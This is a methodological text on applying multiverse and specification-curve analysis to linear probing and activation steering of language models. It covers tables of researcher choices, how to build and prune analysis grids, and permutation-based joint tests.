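| Layer | Best for each model | All other layers | Partly | Scored best |
| Token position | Last | None | – | No |
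| Scaling | Each dimension standardised | None | – | No |
| Probe type | Logistic regression on one layer | Logistic regression on a few neurons from all layers | Yes | Earlier papers |
| Regularisation | Best of eight strengths | The other seven | No | Scored best |
| Selection rule | Highest AUROC on development data | None | – | No |
| Metric | AUROC | Pair accuracy | Yes | Yes: needs no threshold |
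| Baseline | Probability of the sentence | Asking the model | Yes | Yes: prompting can understate ability |

Heyman and Vandeputte (steering personality traits):

| Choice | Option used | Alternatives tried | Reported? | Reason given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast prompts | Five instructions each way, 20 questions | None | – | Earlier paper |
| Extraction position | Answer tokens | None | – | No |
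| Estimator | Trained to imitate a prompt, strength varies by token | Mean difference; constant strength; training on likelihood | Yes | Yes: prompts affect tokens unequally |
| Layer | All | One, mostly taken from an earlier paper | Yes | Yes: prompts act throughout the model |
| Normalisation | Not stated | None | – | No |
| Coefficient | Set to reach a target coherence | Other values from 0 to 10 | Yes | Yes: compares methods at equal coherence |
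| Tokens steered | Question and answer | Answer only | Yes | Made little difference |
| Decoding | Ten sampled answers per question | None | – | Earlier paper |
| Outcome measure | Trait score from a judge | None | – | Earlier paper |
| Judge | Language model (GPT-4.1 mini for coherence) | None | – | Earlier paper |
| Coherence limit | 80 out of 100 | Coherence of prompting | Yes | No |
| Baseline | Prompting | None | – | Yes: steering usually does worse |

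*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (steering 20 concepts):

| Choice | Option used | Alternatives tried | Reported? | Reason given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast prompts | Five pairs, 100 questions | Dropping the least consistent pair | Yes | Earlier paper |
| Extraction position | Average over the answer | Last prompt token | No | Steered better |
| Estimator | Mean difference | Mean of the pairs that agree | Yes | Yes: removes inconsistent pairs |
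| Layer | Best found in a search of all layers | Search of 15 promising layers | Yes | Yes: best layer varies by concept |
| Normalisation | Differences keep their length | Each difference scaled to length 1 | Yes | Yes: limits outliers |
| Coefficient | Best of nine, from 0.5 to 4.5 | The other eight | Partly | Scored best |
| Tokens steered | Every generated token | None | – | No |
| Decoding | Greedy, up to 256 tokens | None | – | No |
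| Outcome measure | Average of concept and coherence scores | Product; adding a relevance score | Partly | Yes: relevance tracked coherence |
| Judge | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-4.1 mini; Nova 2 Lite | Yes | Yes: consistent format, no usage limits |
| Coherence limit | None | None | – | Yes: the outcome score penalises incoherence |
| Baseline | Average of five prompts | Best of the five | Yes | Yes: the vector uses the same five |

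Across the four papers, the researchers tried an alternative for 27 of the 48 choices and reported at least some results for 24 of those 27. They used a single option for the remaining 21 choices. All four papers report alternatives for the layer and for the type of probe or vector, which researchers usually have to tune to get a method working. Neither probing paper varied the chat template, the split or the selection rule, and neither steering paper varied the decoding.

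Some papers don't fully report the alternatives they tried. Heyman and Vandeputte switched off one part of their training objective for a second benchmark because that part had lowered scores in tuning runs, but they don't give those scores. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* leaves the relevance results to its released code. It also gives a stated coefficient range of 0.5 to 4.5 but lists a best coefficient of 4.75 for one concept, so the researchers must have searched beyond that range for at least that concept.

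Picking a setting because it scored best is reasonable, but it makes the choice depend on the data. Ying and colleagues picked their probe by how well it transferred between the five kinds of truth, then reported that transfer as a result. The bias is probably small, since the scores were close to the maximum. They also picked the probe without using the scores on sycophantic lying, where the probes did poorly, so they could not have selected for that failure.

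Copying a setting from an earlier paper avoids tuning it on the new data, but the earlier researchers may have tuned it for a different method. To test how well steering makes models follow instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte used the layers that had worked best for a rival method. If this biased the comparison, it probably favoured the rival, so their own method's better scores are more convincing. They also tuned their settings on two personality traits and evaluated them on three others.

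### Multiplying the options

In a multiverse analysis, researchers call each choice that varies an axis and each option on it a level. If any level can go with any other, the number of specifications is the product of the numbers of levels:

N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ

where kⱼ is the number of levels on axis j and m is the number of axes.

Ying and colleagues tuned five settings on Llama-3.3-70B. They tried 16 layers (every fifth of the model's 80), three probe types, three ways of using tokens in training, scaling on or off, and six penalties. The penalty applies only to logistic regression, so each layer allows 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 versions of logistic regression and 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of the other two probe types. That makes 48 per layer, or 768 specifications across the 16 layers. Multiplying all five settings together would give 1,728, which is too high because it counts each version of the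 other two probe types six times.

Ying and colleagues ran far fewer than 768 because they tuned the axes one after another:

| Step | Held fixed | Varied | New specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic regression, average token, penalty 1 | 16 layers | 16 |
| 2 | Penalty 1 for logistic regression | Five best layers, three probe types, three token options, scaling | 85 |
| 3 | Logistic regression, average token, chosen layer and scaling | Six penalties | 5 |

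The second step has 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 combinations, but five of them repeat the first step. The third step repeats one. That makes 106 specifications, or about 14% of the 768. Ying and colleagues do not say whether they combined scaling with every other option, or whether they tuned the penalty at one layer or five. Depending on what they did, the total could be from 62 to 126, or 8% to 16%.

This is a sensible way to find a good probe with little compute, but it can miss good combinations. The first step ranks layers by how well logistic regression on averaged tokens performs at each one. If a mean-difference probe on the last token worked best at a layer outside the top five, the search would miss that combination.

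The tuning runs also provide little evidence about the paper's most striking result, that probes trained on ordinary truths mostly fail to detect sycophantic lies, because Ying and colleagues scored those runs only on ordinary truths. For sycophantic lies, they report results across layers, for two ways of filtering the examples and in some cases for a second penalty, but not for the other probe types or token options. The penalty did affect a related result. In two Qwen models, they found that chat training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods only when the probe's penalty is 1, not when it is the 10⁻⁴ they had selected.

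The 768 specifications cover only what Ying and colleagues tuned. Including all 80 layers would raise the number to 3,840, and combining each of these specifications with each of the two filters would double it to 7,680. The chat template, split and metric would still be fixed.

Testing every specification is harder in steering because each one requires the model to write new answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* considers 80 layers, nine coefficients and three ways of building the vector, or 2,160 combinations per concept and 43,200 across all 20 concepts. The researchers report about 9,000 runs on this model, roughly a fifth of the total. At five minutes per run on two GPUs, those took about 1,500 GPU-hours, and the full set would take about 7,200. Their search algorithm favors settings similar to those that have already scored well. It finds good settings quickly,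 but the average score of its runs would probably overstate how well a typical setting works.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested a larger share of their possible combinations. They compared single-layer and all-layer steering, constant and varying strength, up to three training objectives, and two sets of steered tokens. These options allow 20 combinations, because the mean difference works only with constant strength. They report results for 13 of them on personality traits, and six of the seven missing combinations use all-layer steering.

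Wang and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of six models with each of eight penalties. The models have 180 layers in total, so this produced 1,440 probes. For each model, they tested only the best probe on the benchmarks. They had already done most of the work for a small multiverse analysis, and could have completed it by testing the other probes too.

Totals like these can include near copies, such as probes that differ only in their penalty, as well as combinations that no researcher would defend.

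### Earlier counts in psychology and brain imaging

Psychologists have made much broader lists of choices. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, listed 34 researcher degrees of freedom, from forming a hypothesis to writing up the results. According to *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*, a typical psychology experiment involves at least 15 choices in the analysis alone.

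Several items on the list of 34 come before any of the choices in the tables above, such as starting without a hypothesis, leaving the direction of the expected effect open, and measuring extra variables that might prove useful later. Probing researchers have similar freedom. Someone who tests ten concepts and writes a paper about the one that works has made an important choice before picking a layer, and a table of probe settings would not include it.

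Wicherts and colleagues intended the list partly as a checklist for judging preregistrations, which are dated, public records of hypotheses and analysis rules made before researchers see the data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* turned 29 of the 34 items into a coding protocol. It left out the other five, which concern reporting problems such as hiding failed studies, because nobody could judge them from a preregistration.

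Brain imaging gives a better sense of how quickly options multiply. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, took a single brain-imaging experiment and identified ten analysis steps that researchers carry out in different ways. He allowed two to four options for each step and ran every combination, which gave 6,912 pipelines. Applying five methods of correcting for multiple comparisons to each pipeline produced 34,560 maps of apparently significant brain activity. To give 6,912 combinations, six of the steps must have had two options, three must have had three, and one must have had four.

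## Deciding which alternative analyses to include

Combining every option with every other produces some analyses that don't belong in a multiverse because they contain mistakes, answer a different question, or are clearly worse than the alternatives. Researchers should remove these before running the analyses, because afterwards they will know which removals help their conclusion.

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, set out a procedure for researchers in any discipline. Adapted to probing and steering, it has seven steps:

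1. State the claim and the metric.
2. List the choices and the options for each.
3. Correct errors.
4. Remove combinations that nobody could defend.
5. Sort the remaining alternatives by whether they are interchangeable ways of testing the claim.
6. Count the specifications, and reduce the number if there are too many to run.
7. Preregister the final set, along with the exclusions and the reasons for them.

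In the fourth step, Short and colleagues ask whether researchers could defend a specification to reviewers if it were the only analysis in the paper. The fifth step is stricter and keeps only specifications that are interchangeable. In a behavioural experiment, for example, researchers could defend reporting either the share of correct answers or a score that corrects for a bias towards one answer, but the two aren't interchangeable because they measure different things. Short and colleagues treat the fifth step as optional. Researchers who want to know why published results disagree can keep every defensible specification, while those testing a single claim may want only the interchangeable ones.

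### Errors are not alternatives

Yen's study of context and memory contains two errors that could be mistaken for analytic choices. One was splitting paired examples at random. Each pair had one version in which the text conflicted with the model's memory and one in which it did not, and the random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. At layer 8, the probe's test accuracy was 0.244, far worse than guessing, because test examples closely resembled training examples with the opposite label. When Yen kept each pair in the same set, accuracy rose to 0.56.

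The second error was a duplicate start-of-text token, which the code added even though the chat template had already inserted one. With the duplicate, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.534 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59), no better than chance. Removing it changed both the selected layer and the AUROC. Yen doesn't interpret the corrected AUROC because the study didn't check how random directions would score on that model.

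Splitting the pairs and duplicating the token are errors that nobody would defend once they had noticed them, so a multiverse shouldn't include them as options. The corrected run replaces the faulty one. If researchers kept both ways of splitting, half of their specifications would be invalid, and the spread of results would partly reflect a bug.

The score alone can't show whether a run contains an error. The 0.244 looked suspicious because it was below chance, but a leak that raised accuracy to 0.9 might have looked like a success. Yen's corrected probes also scored below chance at some layers when applied to the model's claims about biographies, with an AUROC of 0.22 at layer 8. These results belong in the multiverse, and random directions often scored as low. Researchers should therefore run the same checks on every specification, including those with results they like.

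### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain alternatives

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that specifications with poor options can quickly outnumber those without. Suppose an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Only one of the 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option for every choice. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%. The median across all specifications would provide little information about the effect, although the number of specifications would make the analysis look thorough.

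"A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse" sorts alternative analyses into three types. Equivalent alternatives should give practically the same answer, apart from chance variation. Non-equivalent alternatives should give different answers for a known reason: one measures the concept better, estimates a different effect, or is much less precise. Alternatives are uncertain when researchers have no good grounds for calling them equivalent or non-equivalent, or suspect a difference but can't tell which option is better.

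| Type | Probing example | Steering example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Two random splits of the same statement pairs | Two random samples of 200 contrast prompts from one pool | Include both in one grid |
| Non-equivalent | False statements that all contain "not", or false statements made in several ways | Measuring formality by counting contractions, or with a judge that agrees with human ratings | Keep the better option |
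| Uncertain | Activation at the last token, or the average over all tokens | Vector from the end of the prompt, or from the average over the answer | Run both and report them separately |

Equivalent alternatives can give noticeably different numbers. Over 20 random splits of Yen's training data, the standard deviation of the AUROC at a given layer ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. No split was better justified than another, but at the less stable layers the result from a single split could have misled a reader.

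If two options are non-equivalent because they estimate different effects, neither is necessarily inferior. Researchers interested in both effects can run a separate grid of analyses for each.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrate the approach with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation increases depression with a true standardised effect of 0.20. They first combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four ways of handling outliers, giving 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were statistically significant, some of them in the wrong direction. A reader would probably have concluded there was no effect.

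They then kept two measures of inflammation and three rules for removing outliers, and treated the role of fatigue as uncertain. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, the analysis should not control for it. If inflammation causes depression through fatigue, an estimate of the direct effect should control for it. This gave two grids of six specifications, one without the control for fatigue and one with it. Without the control, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16. With it, they ranged from −0.04 to 0.01 and none was significant.

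The first grid matched the process that generated the data, but researchers could not have learned this from the results alone. Separating the grids showed that the disagreement came from one assumption, and researchers would need other evidence to decide whether it holds. Sorting the choices is usually harder than it was in this simulation, because Del Giudice and Gangestad generated the data themselves and knew which measures were good. Researchers who train probes know much less about which options are better, so they will probably have to label more of their choices uncertain.

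Sorting also gives researchers another way to choose the results they want. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must justify each classification with evidence or theory. They allow researchers to drop a poor measure after seeing the data, as long as the reason is independent of the effect under study. For example, a steering researcher could drop a judge because its scores disagree with human ratings, but not because they show a small steering effect.

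### Crossed and nested axes

Two axes are crossed if every level of one can be combined with every level of the other. Layer and token position are crossed, so 12 layers and two positions give 24 combinations. An axis is nested if it exists only under certain levels of another. For example, penalty strength exists only for probes that use a penalty.

*Boba* (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020), which presents software for multiverse analysis, gives a small example. An analyst applies one of two cut-offs to the data and fits either a standard or a Bayesian model. Only the Bayesian model needs a further choice between two probability distributions. Each cut-off therefore allows one standard and two Bayesian analyses, for a total of six. Multiplying the number of options for all three choices would give eight.

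Crossing axes can also combine levels that make sense separately but not together. For example, Short and colleagues note that a strict rule for removing outliers may leave too little data for a complex model. Similarly, linear discriminant analysis has to estimate how all the dimensions of the activations vary together. With 500 texts and 4,096 dimensions, it can't do so without an extra constraint. An R package described in MU Collective's *A discussion on branches in the multiverse* lists all combinations and then deletes those that break a dependency that researchers have stated.

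Some settings have to change together. If researchers train a probe on statements presented as the model's reply, they would normally test it on statements presented the same way, so two templates give two options rather than four combinations of training and test template. The four combinations would make sense only if the claim were that the probe transfers between templates.

The options for choosing a layer are easy to miscount. "Train a probe at layer 14" is one specification, and so is "train a probe at every layer, keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, and test only that one". In a 32-layer model, the second involves training 32 probes, but it counts once because it produces one test result. A layer axis with all 32 fixed layers and this rule would therefore have 33 levels. The rule also has choices nested under it, such as the size of the validation set.

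A rule for selecting a layer and a fixed choice of layer 14 are different specifications even if the rule picks layer 14, because the rule might pick another layer in a new sample. But in the current data they give the same result, so a grid that includes both would count that result twice. Researchers can avoid this by including only fixed layers or only selection rules, depending on the claim they are testing. Trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best score is an error and does not count as another selection rule.

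A valid selection rule can still lead to a poor choice of layer. Even after Yen corrected the split, selecting layers by validation accuracy would have favored layer 20 (0.88) over layer 28 (0.82), although layer 28 was much better.

### Who chooses the levels

The easiest source of levels is published work. A researcher who finds one truth probe trained on the last token and another on the average over all tokens can include both and cite a precedent for each. But a grid based only on published choices leaves out any option the field hasn't tried. For example, neither of the probing papers tabulated in the previous section varied the chat template. Researchers can also ask outside experts, who may know of reasonable options that nobody has published.

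The psychologists Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues (2025) combined the two sources in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions*. They studied semantic priming, in which people recognise a word such as "dog" faster after a related word such as "cat". They asked whether the word pairs that show strong priming in English also show it in German.

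They collected options from 34 papers and from a survey with 64 usable responses. This produced 18 choices with two to 25 options each, or 1,703,116,800 specifications. They then asked the same pool of researchers to judge every option, and 56 replied. Keeping only the options that a majority considered appropriate reduced the number of specifications to 11,520. They ran these with the processing steps in two orders, and the correlation between the languages was always between 0.27 and 0.31.

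Both sources were useful, since some options that the majority endorsed came only from the papers and others only from the survey. But keeping only majority-endorsed options may have made the finding look more robust. When Heyman and colleagues ran each expert's preferred analysis instead, 53 usable analyses gave correlations from 0.20 to 0.33. The cluster of lowest correlations came entirely from analyses that removed participants whose reaction-time distribution had more than one peak. Most experts had not endorsed that step, so the larger grid left out the option that seemed to matter most.

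A majority vote measures what is conventional, which may differ from what is correct. The organisers also still have to make choices, such as how to group the suggestions and turn them into code. The project took about 15 months, including ten days of computation, so this approach makes more sense for a question that many studies share than for a single probing paper. Heyman and colleagues suggest that later studies could reuse the resulting grid. Researchers can also have AI agents draw up the list, as a later section describes.

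### When the grid is too large

Heyman and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for including an option, for example from 50% to 60% of experts, or drawing a random sample of specifications. They also suggest running the grid on pilot data or part of the data to find which choices matter, then applying a smaller grid to the full dataset. Researchers who do this should explain how they picked the smaller grid, because a choice that makes no difference in a small sample could still matter in the full dataset.

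If 80% of all specifications support a claim, a random sample of 500 will usually estimate that share to within 3.5 percentage points, however large the grid is. But the sample can miss rare exceptions: if one specification in 1,000 reverses the conclusion, there is about a 61% chance that a sample of 500 includes none of them. Short and colleagues also describe using machine learning to predict the results of specifications that nobody has run, though researchers need to check these predictions against real runs.

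Probing grids often take little enough compute to run in full. Researchers run the model once over the texts, store the activations, and reuse them for every layer, probe type, penalty and metric. For 2,000 texts, storing one token's activations at 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions takes about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number. In Yen's study, one pass of generating, labelling and extracting the data took 7 to 12 minutes on one GPU. Comparing the probes with random directions and with probes trained on shuffled labels took about 1.5 hours on an ordinary processor. Changing the chat template or the texts changes the activations, so it requires another pass through the model.

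Researchers have to generate new answers for every combination of layer, vector and coefficient in a steering grid, but they can reuse those answers for later choices, such as the judge, the metric and the coherence limit. With 100 combinations of steering settings and six ways of scoring, they get 600 specifications from 100 sets of answers. It therefore makes sense to include every defensible way of scoring and, if they can't run every combination of steering settings, to run a sample of those combinations.

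### From twelve choices to a final grid

Suppose researchers want to test the claim that standard linear probes can distinguish true statements from false ones throughout layers 11–22 of a 32-layer chat model, as measured by AUROC on unseen statements. The example below starts with a few plausible options for each of the twelve choices in a probing study.

| Choice | Candidate options | Number | Decision |
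|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Known facts; the model's own answers | 2 | Known facts, because the claim is about truth |
| Contrast texts | Swapped word; added "not"; mixture of changes | 3 | Drop added "not" |
| Chat template | User's message; model's reply; none | 3 | Uncertain: keep all, report separately |
| Split | Five folds by statement; five folds by pair | 2 | By pair; the other is an error |
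| Layer | 1 to 32 | 32 | 11 to 22, as the claim states |
| Token position | Last; average | 2 | Uncertain: keep both, report separately |
| Scaling | On; off | 2 | Keep both |
| Probe type | Logistic regression; mean difference; linear discriminant analysis | 3 | Keep all |
| Regularisation | Six penalty strengths | 6 | Keep three, for logistic regression only |
| Selection rule | Best validation score; best transfer | 2 | Unnecessary with fixed layers and penalties |
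| Metric | AUROC; accuracy; pair accuracy | 3 | AUROC, as the claim states |
| Baseline | Text-only classifier; shuffled labels | 2 | Run both alongside every specification |

Multiplying the options gives almost a million specifications, and the decisions in the table reduce them to 1,440:

| Step | Specifications left |
|---|---|
| Multiply all the options | 995,328 |
| Keep statement pairs together in the split | 497,664 |
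| Fix the labels, metric and range of layers | 31,104 |
| Remove the selection rule | 15,552 |
| Stop treating the baseline as an axis | 7,776 |
| Drop false statements that all contain "not" | 5,184 |
| Nest the penalty under logistic regression | 2,304 |
| Keep three penalties instead of six | 1,440 |

Nesting the penalty under logistic regression reduces the grid from 3 × 6 = 18 combinations to eight: six versions of logistic regression and one version of each of the other two probes. Neighbouring penalties often give nearly the same probe, and including all six would make logistic regression 75% of the grid. Keeping only a weak, a medium and a strong penalty lowers its share to 60%.

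The three templates and two token positions divide the 1,440 specifications into six grids of 240. Each grid combines two kinds of contrast text, 12 layers, two scaling options and five versions of the probe. A critic might argue that the choice of probe type is uncertain too. Reporting the three probe types separately would produce 18 grids instead of six, but the researchers would still run the same 1,440 specifications.

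The model has to process only six sets of texts, one for each combination of template and contrast text. With five folds, the researchers then train 7,200 probes, not counting the baselines. At three seconds each, that would take six hours on one processor. By comparison, 1,440 steering runs on Llama-3.3-70B would take about 240 GPU-hours at the speed reported in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*

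Before training the probes, the researchers preregister both tables, their reasons for each decision and their plan for summarising the results. Short and colleagues recommend this because researchers who have not committed to a grid can still drop specifications with unfavourable results.

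## Running the analyses and reading the specification curve

Running a preregistered grid mostly takes computing time, but interpreting the results is harder. A grid of 1,440 probes gives 1,440 scores, but they may all come from the same few hundred statements. If so, they provide much less evidence than 1,440 independent scores would.

### From a grid of p-values to a specification curve

The psychologists who introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 demonstrated it on a published claim that fertility affects the religiosity and politics of single women differently from those of women in relationships. The original researchers had run two studies, with 275 and 502 women, and analysed each in one way. The psychologists varied five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one person counts as single. After removing inconsistent combinations,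 they had 120 specifications for the first study and 210 for the second.

The multiverse analysis produced a p-value for every specification. In the first study, the original result for religiosity was significant (p = .012), but only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a p-value below .05. In the second study, 88 of the 210 did. A grid of the second study's p-values, with one cell per specification, showed that most of the significant results for religiosity disappeared when women who were dating counted as being in a relationship, so a clearer survey question would have removed much of the uncertainty. The paper suggests averaging the p-values as a rough summary but offers no formal test of the whole set.

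Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added such a test and plotted the estimates themselves, which show an effect's size and direction as well as whether it is significant. One of their examples was a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. By varying choices such as which extreme storms to exclude, how to measure femininity and which regression to use, they obtained 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a more feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. All but 24 estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant. The choices marked beneath the curve showed that only unusual combinations produced a negative estimate.

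### Why researchers cannot pool the p-values

Fisher's method combines p-values from independent studies by adding their logarithms, so it can greatly overstate the evidence when applied to specifications run on the same data. Suppose 24 specifications each give p = .10. Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of about one in a million, which would be correct if the results came from 24 separate experiments. But if the specifications were near copies run on the same data, the evidence would still be p = .10.

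Specifications in a multiverse usually resemble copies more than separate experiments. If a test set happens to contain many easy statements, nearly every probe will score well on it. When k estimates are equally noisy and every pair has a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent estimates. With 24 specifications and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1.

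### Testing the whole curve at once

Simonsohn and colleagues' joint test avoids the problem by measuring what the whole curve looks like when there is no effect. They shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removed any real link between names and deaths but left the rest of the data unchanged. They reran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets and compared three summaries of the real curve with the same summaries of the shuffled ones. They ran the same test on two claims from an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs under randomly assigned names.

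| Claim | Median effect | Share with expected sign | Share significant with expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = .459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = .156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = .850) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < .002) | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 85 of 90 (p < .002) |
| These applicants gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less (p = .030) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

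Each p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with a result at least as extreme as the real one, with exact ties counting half. For callbacks, all 90 specifications had the expected sign, but the p-value for that summary was .125. No result can be more extreme than 90 out of 90, so about a quarter of the shuffled datasets must also have had the same sign in all 90 specifications. When specifications share data, agreement on the direction of an effect is weak evidence. The other two summaries supported the callback finding much more strongly.

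For the claim about better CVs, only one of the three p-values is below .05. A researcher who picked the summary after seeing the results could call that finding robust or fragile, so the preregistration should name the summary. Even the method's inventors have changed their choice, and their 2020 version uses the average Z-statistic, where Z is an estimate divided by its standard error, instead of the share of estimates with the expected sign, according to Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*.

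Shuffling works when the original researchers assigned the treatment at random. For other data, Simonsohn and colleagues modify the data so that the effect is absent, then bootstrap it by drawing new samples with replacement. The joint test can remain accurate even when the individual tests are faulty. The supplement to the published version of *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) reports simulations of five regressions with no real effect, using data that broke the regressions' assumptions. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the joint test's false-positive rate stayed at or slightly above the intended 5%.

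A significant joint test shows only that at least one specification has an effect, as Vesely and Andreella (2026) point out in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*. Their method also gives a lower limit on how many specifications have an effect, and a corrected p-value for each specification. Researchers can then choose a specification after seeing the results without raising the false-positive rate. The method allows for clustered data, such as several test items made from the same statement. It tests regression coefficients, so probing researchers would have to adapt it to scores such as AUROC.

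### When the median misleads

Semken and Rossell argue that the median of a specification curve is often the wrong thing to test. In their simplest simulation, a treatment has no effect on an outcome once the analysis controls for a third variable. The estimate was close to 0 with the control and close to 1 without it, so the median was about 0.5, and the joint test indicated an effect in all 100 simulated datasets. More data would not help, because the median would stay near 0.5.

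The median can also hide opposite effects. Semken and Rossell reanalysed data on technology and teenagers' well-being. Compared with teenagers who did not use social media, those who used it for at least seven hours had 2.72 times the odds of self-reported depressive symptoms but 0.49 times the odds of serious difficulties reported by their parents. A median taken over both kinds of report can be close to zero even though neither association is.

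Their alternative is Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to the specifications that the data support. The weight of specification s is approximately

wₛ = exp(−EBICₛ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−EBICⱼ/2)

where the EBIC (extended Bayesian information criterion) is lower for models that fit the data well with few variables. If two specifications have EBICs 10 points apart, the better one gets over 99% of the weight. In the simulation, this method correctly put almost all the weight on the specification with the control, and it gave no false positives. Semken and Rossell also recommend reporting each outcome separately.

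The simulation is weaker evidence against the joint test than it looks. Semken and Rossell generated the control variable from the treatment, so the estimate of 1 is also correct as an estimate of how much the outcome changes with the treatment when the control is free to change too. The two specifications have different estimands, and researchers who sorted their alternatives beforehand would have put them in separate grids.

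Bayesian weights compare how well models predict the same outcome, so they can't show which of two judges measures formality better. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of a causal effect. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's example, models that control for fatigue would get more weight because fatigue helps to predict depression, even in the case where controlling for it is a mistake.

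### Shuffling the labels in a probing grid

The joint test adapts easily to probes, because researchers can remove the effect by shuffling the labels that the probes learn from:

1. Run every specification with the real labels and compute one summary of the results, such as the median AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels within groups of related examples.
3. Rerun the whole grid with the shuffled labels, including any step that selects a layer or a penalty, and compute the same summary.
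4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

If B is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real summary) / (B + 1)

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about .048.

Shuffling labels within groups keeps the structure of the data. With pairs of true and false statements, researchers can swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs, as Vicidomini did. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which probes how language models represent the bearing of evidence on causal questions, applies this idea to four labels, shuffling them separately within each scenario. In one test, it also reselects the penalty for each of the 1,000 permutations.

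Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (*One Mistake, Three Layers*, 2026) probed a model that predicts protein structures, looking for the parts of each protein that bind other molecules. They shuffled labels within each protein because shuffling across proteins would have changed how many binding parts each protein had and made the threshold for a real signal too low.

They also used the same shuffle at every layer. This matters because they were looking for the first layer at which the probe's score rises above chance and stays there. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a lucky score at one layer often continues at the next. When they required three consecutive layers above the threshold, between 12% and 17% of the shuffled runs seemed to contain a signal. Requiring five reduced this to between 4% and 7%, close to the intended 5%. Separate shuffles for each layer would have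 broken up the lucky streaks and hidden the high false positive rate. In a larger grid, a statement that appears in three chat templates should likewise have the same shuffled label in all three.

A shuffling test can overstate the evidence if it doesn't repeat every step of the analysis on the shuffled labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) examines a direction in activation space that seems to order social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the researchers kept the direction fixed while shuffling the roles' labels. It was weaker when they rebuilt the direction from the shuffled labels each time, because a rebuilt direction can partly fit even random labels.

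The summary should match the claim. If the claim is that a probe can decode the concept at some layer, researchers should record the highest score across layers in each shuffle, as Vicidomini did. The reasoning comes from brain imaging, where researchers test thousands of locations at once. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its highest score passes the threshold. A threshold that the highest score passes in only 5% of shuffles therefore limits the chance of any false positive in the whole search to 5%.

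The score the best layer reaches by chance depends on the model and the data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect whether four language models had answered medical questions correctly, with the questions written in four styles. With shuffled labels, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 across models and styles. The scores with real labels, from 0.71 to 0.77, were well above this range.

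The same approach works for searches over much more than layers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looks for features that respond more in one condition than in another. These features are directions that a separate network learns from the activations. The largest difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

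If some layers give noisier scores than others, the highest shuffled score will usually come from a noisy layer, and a modest but reliable signal elsewhere may go undetected. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting each layer's average shuffled score from its scores and dividing by the spread of its shuffled scores before taking the maximum. A claim that a probe works at every layer in a range doesn't require taking the maximum, because each layer has to pass its own 5% test and adding layers only makes the claim harder to support.

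Rerunning a whole grid can take a long time. The 1,440-specification grid in the previous section takes six hours on one processor, so 100 shuffles would take 600 hours, or a little over nine hours on 64 processors. Some probes, though not logistic regression, allow a shortcut. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. Researchers can compute the matrix once for each layer and split of the data and reuse it for every shuffle. The paper estimates that the shuffling stage, with 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers and five folds, takes seconds on a laptop.

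### Comparing a model with an untrained one

Shuffled labels can rule out luck, but a probe that beats them may still be using information the model never had to learn. For example, a review that contains the word "terrible" is probably negative, and even a network with random weights preserves some information about which words it received. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes comparing the model with networks that have the same architecture but random weights. Researchers run the same probing method on each random network and use the p-value formula above, with random networks in place of shuffles.

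In one test, the researchers trained probes to detect whether film reviews were positive, using activations from BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random networks only at the middle layers.

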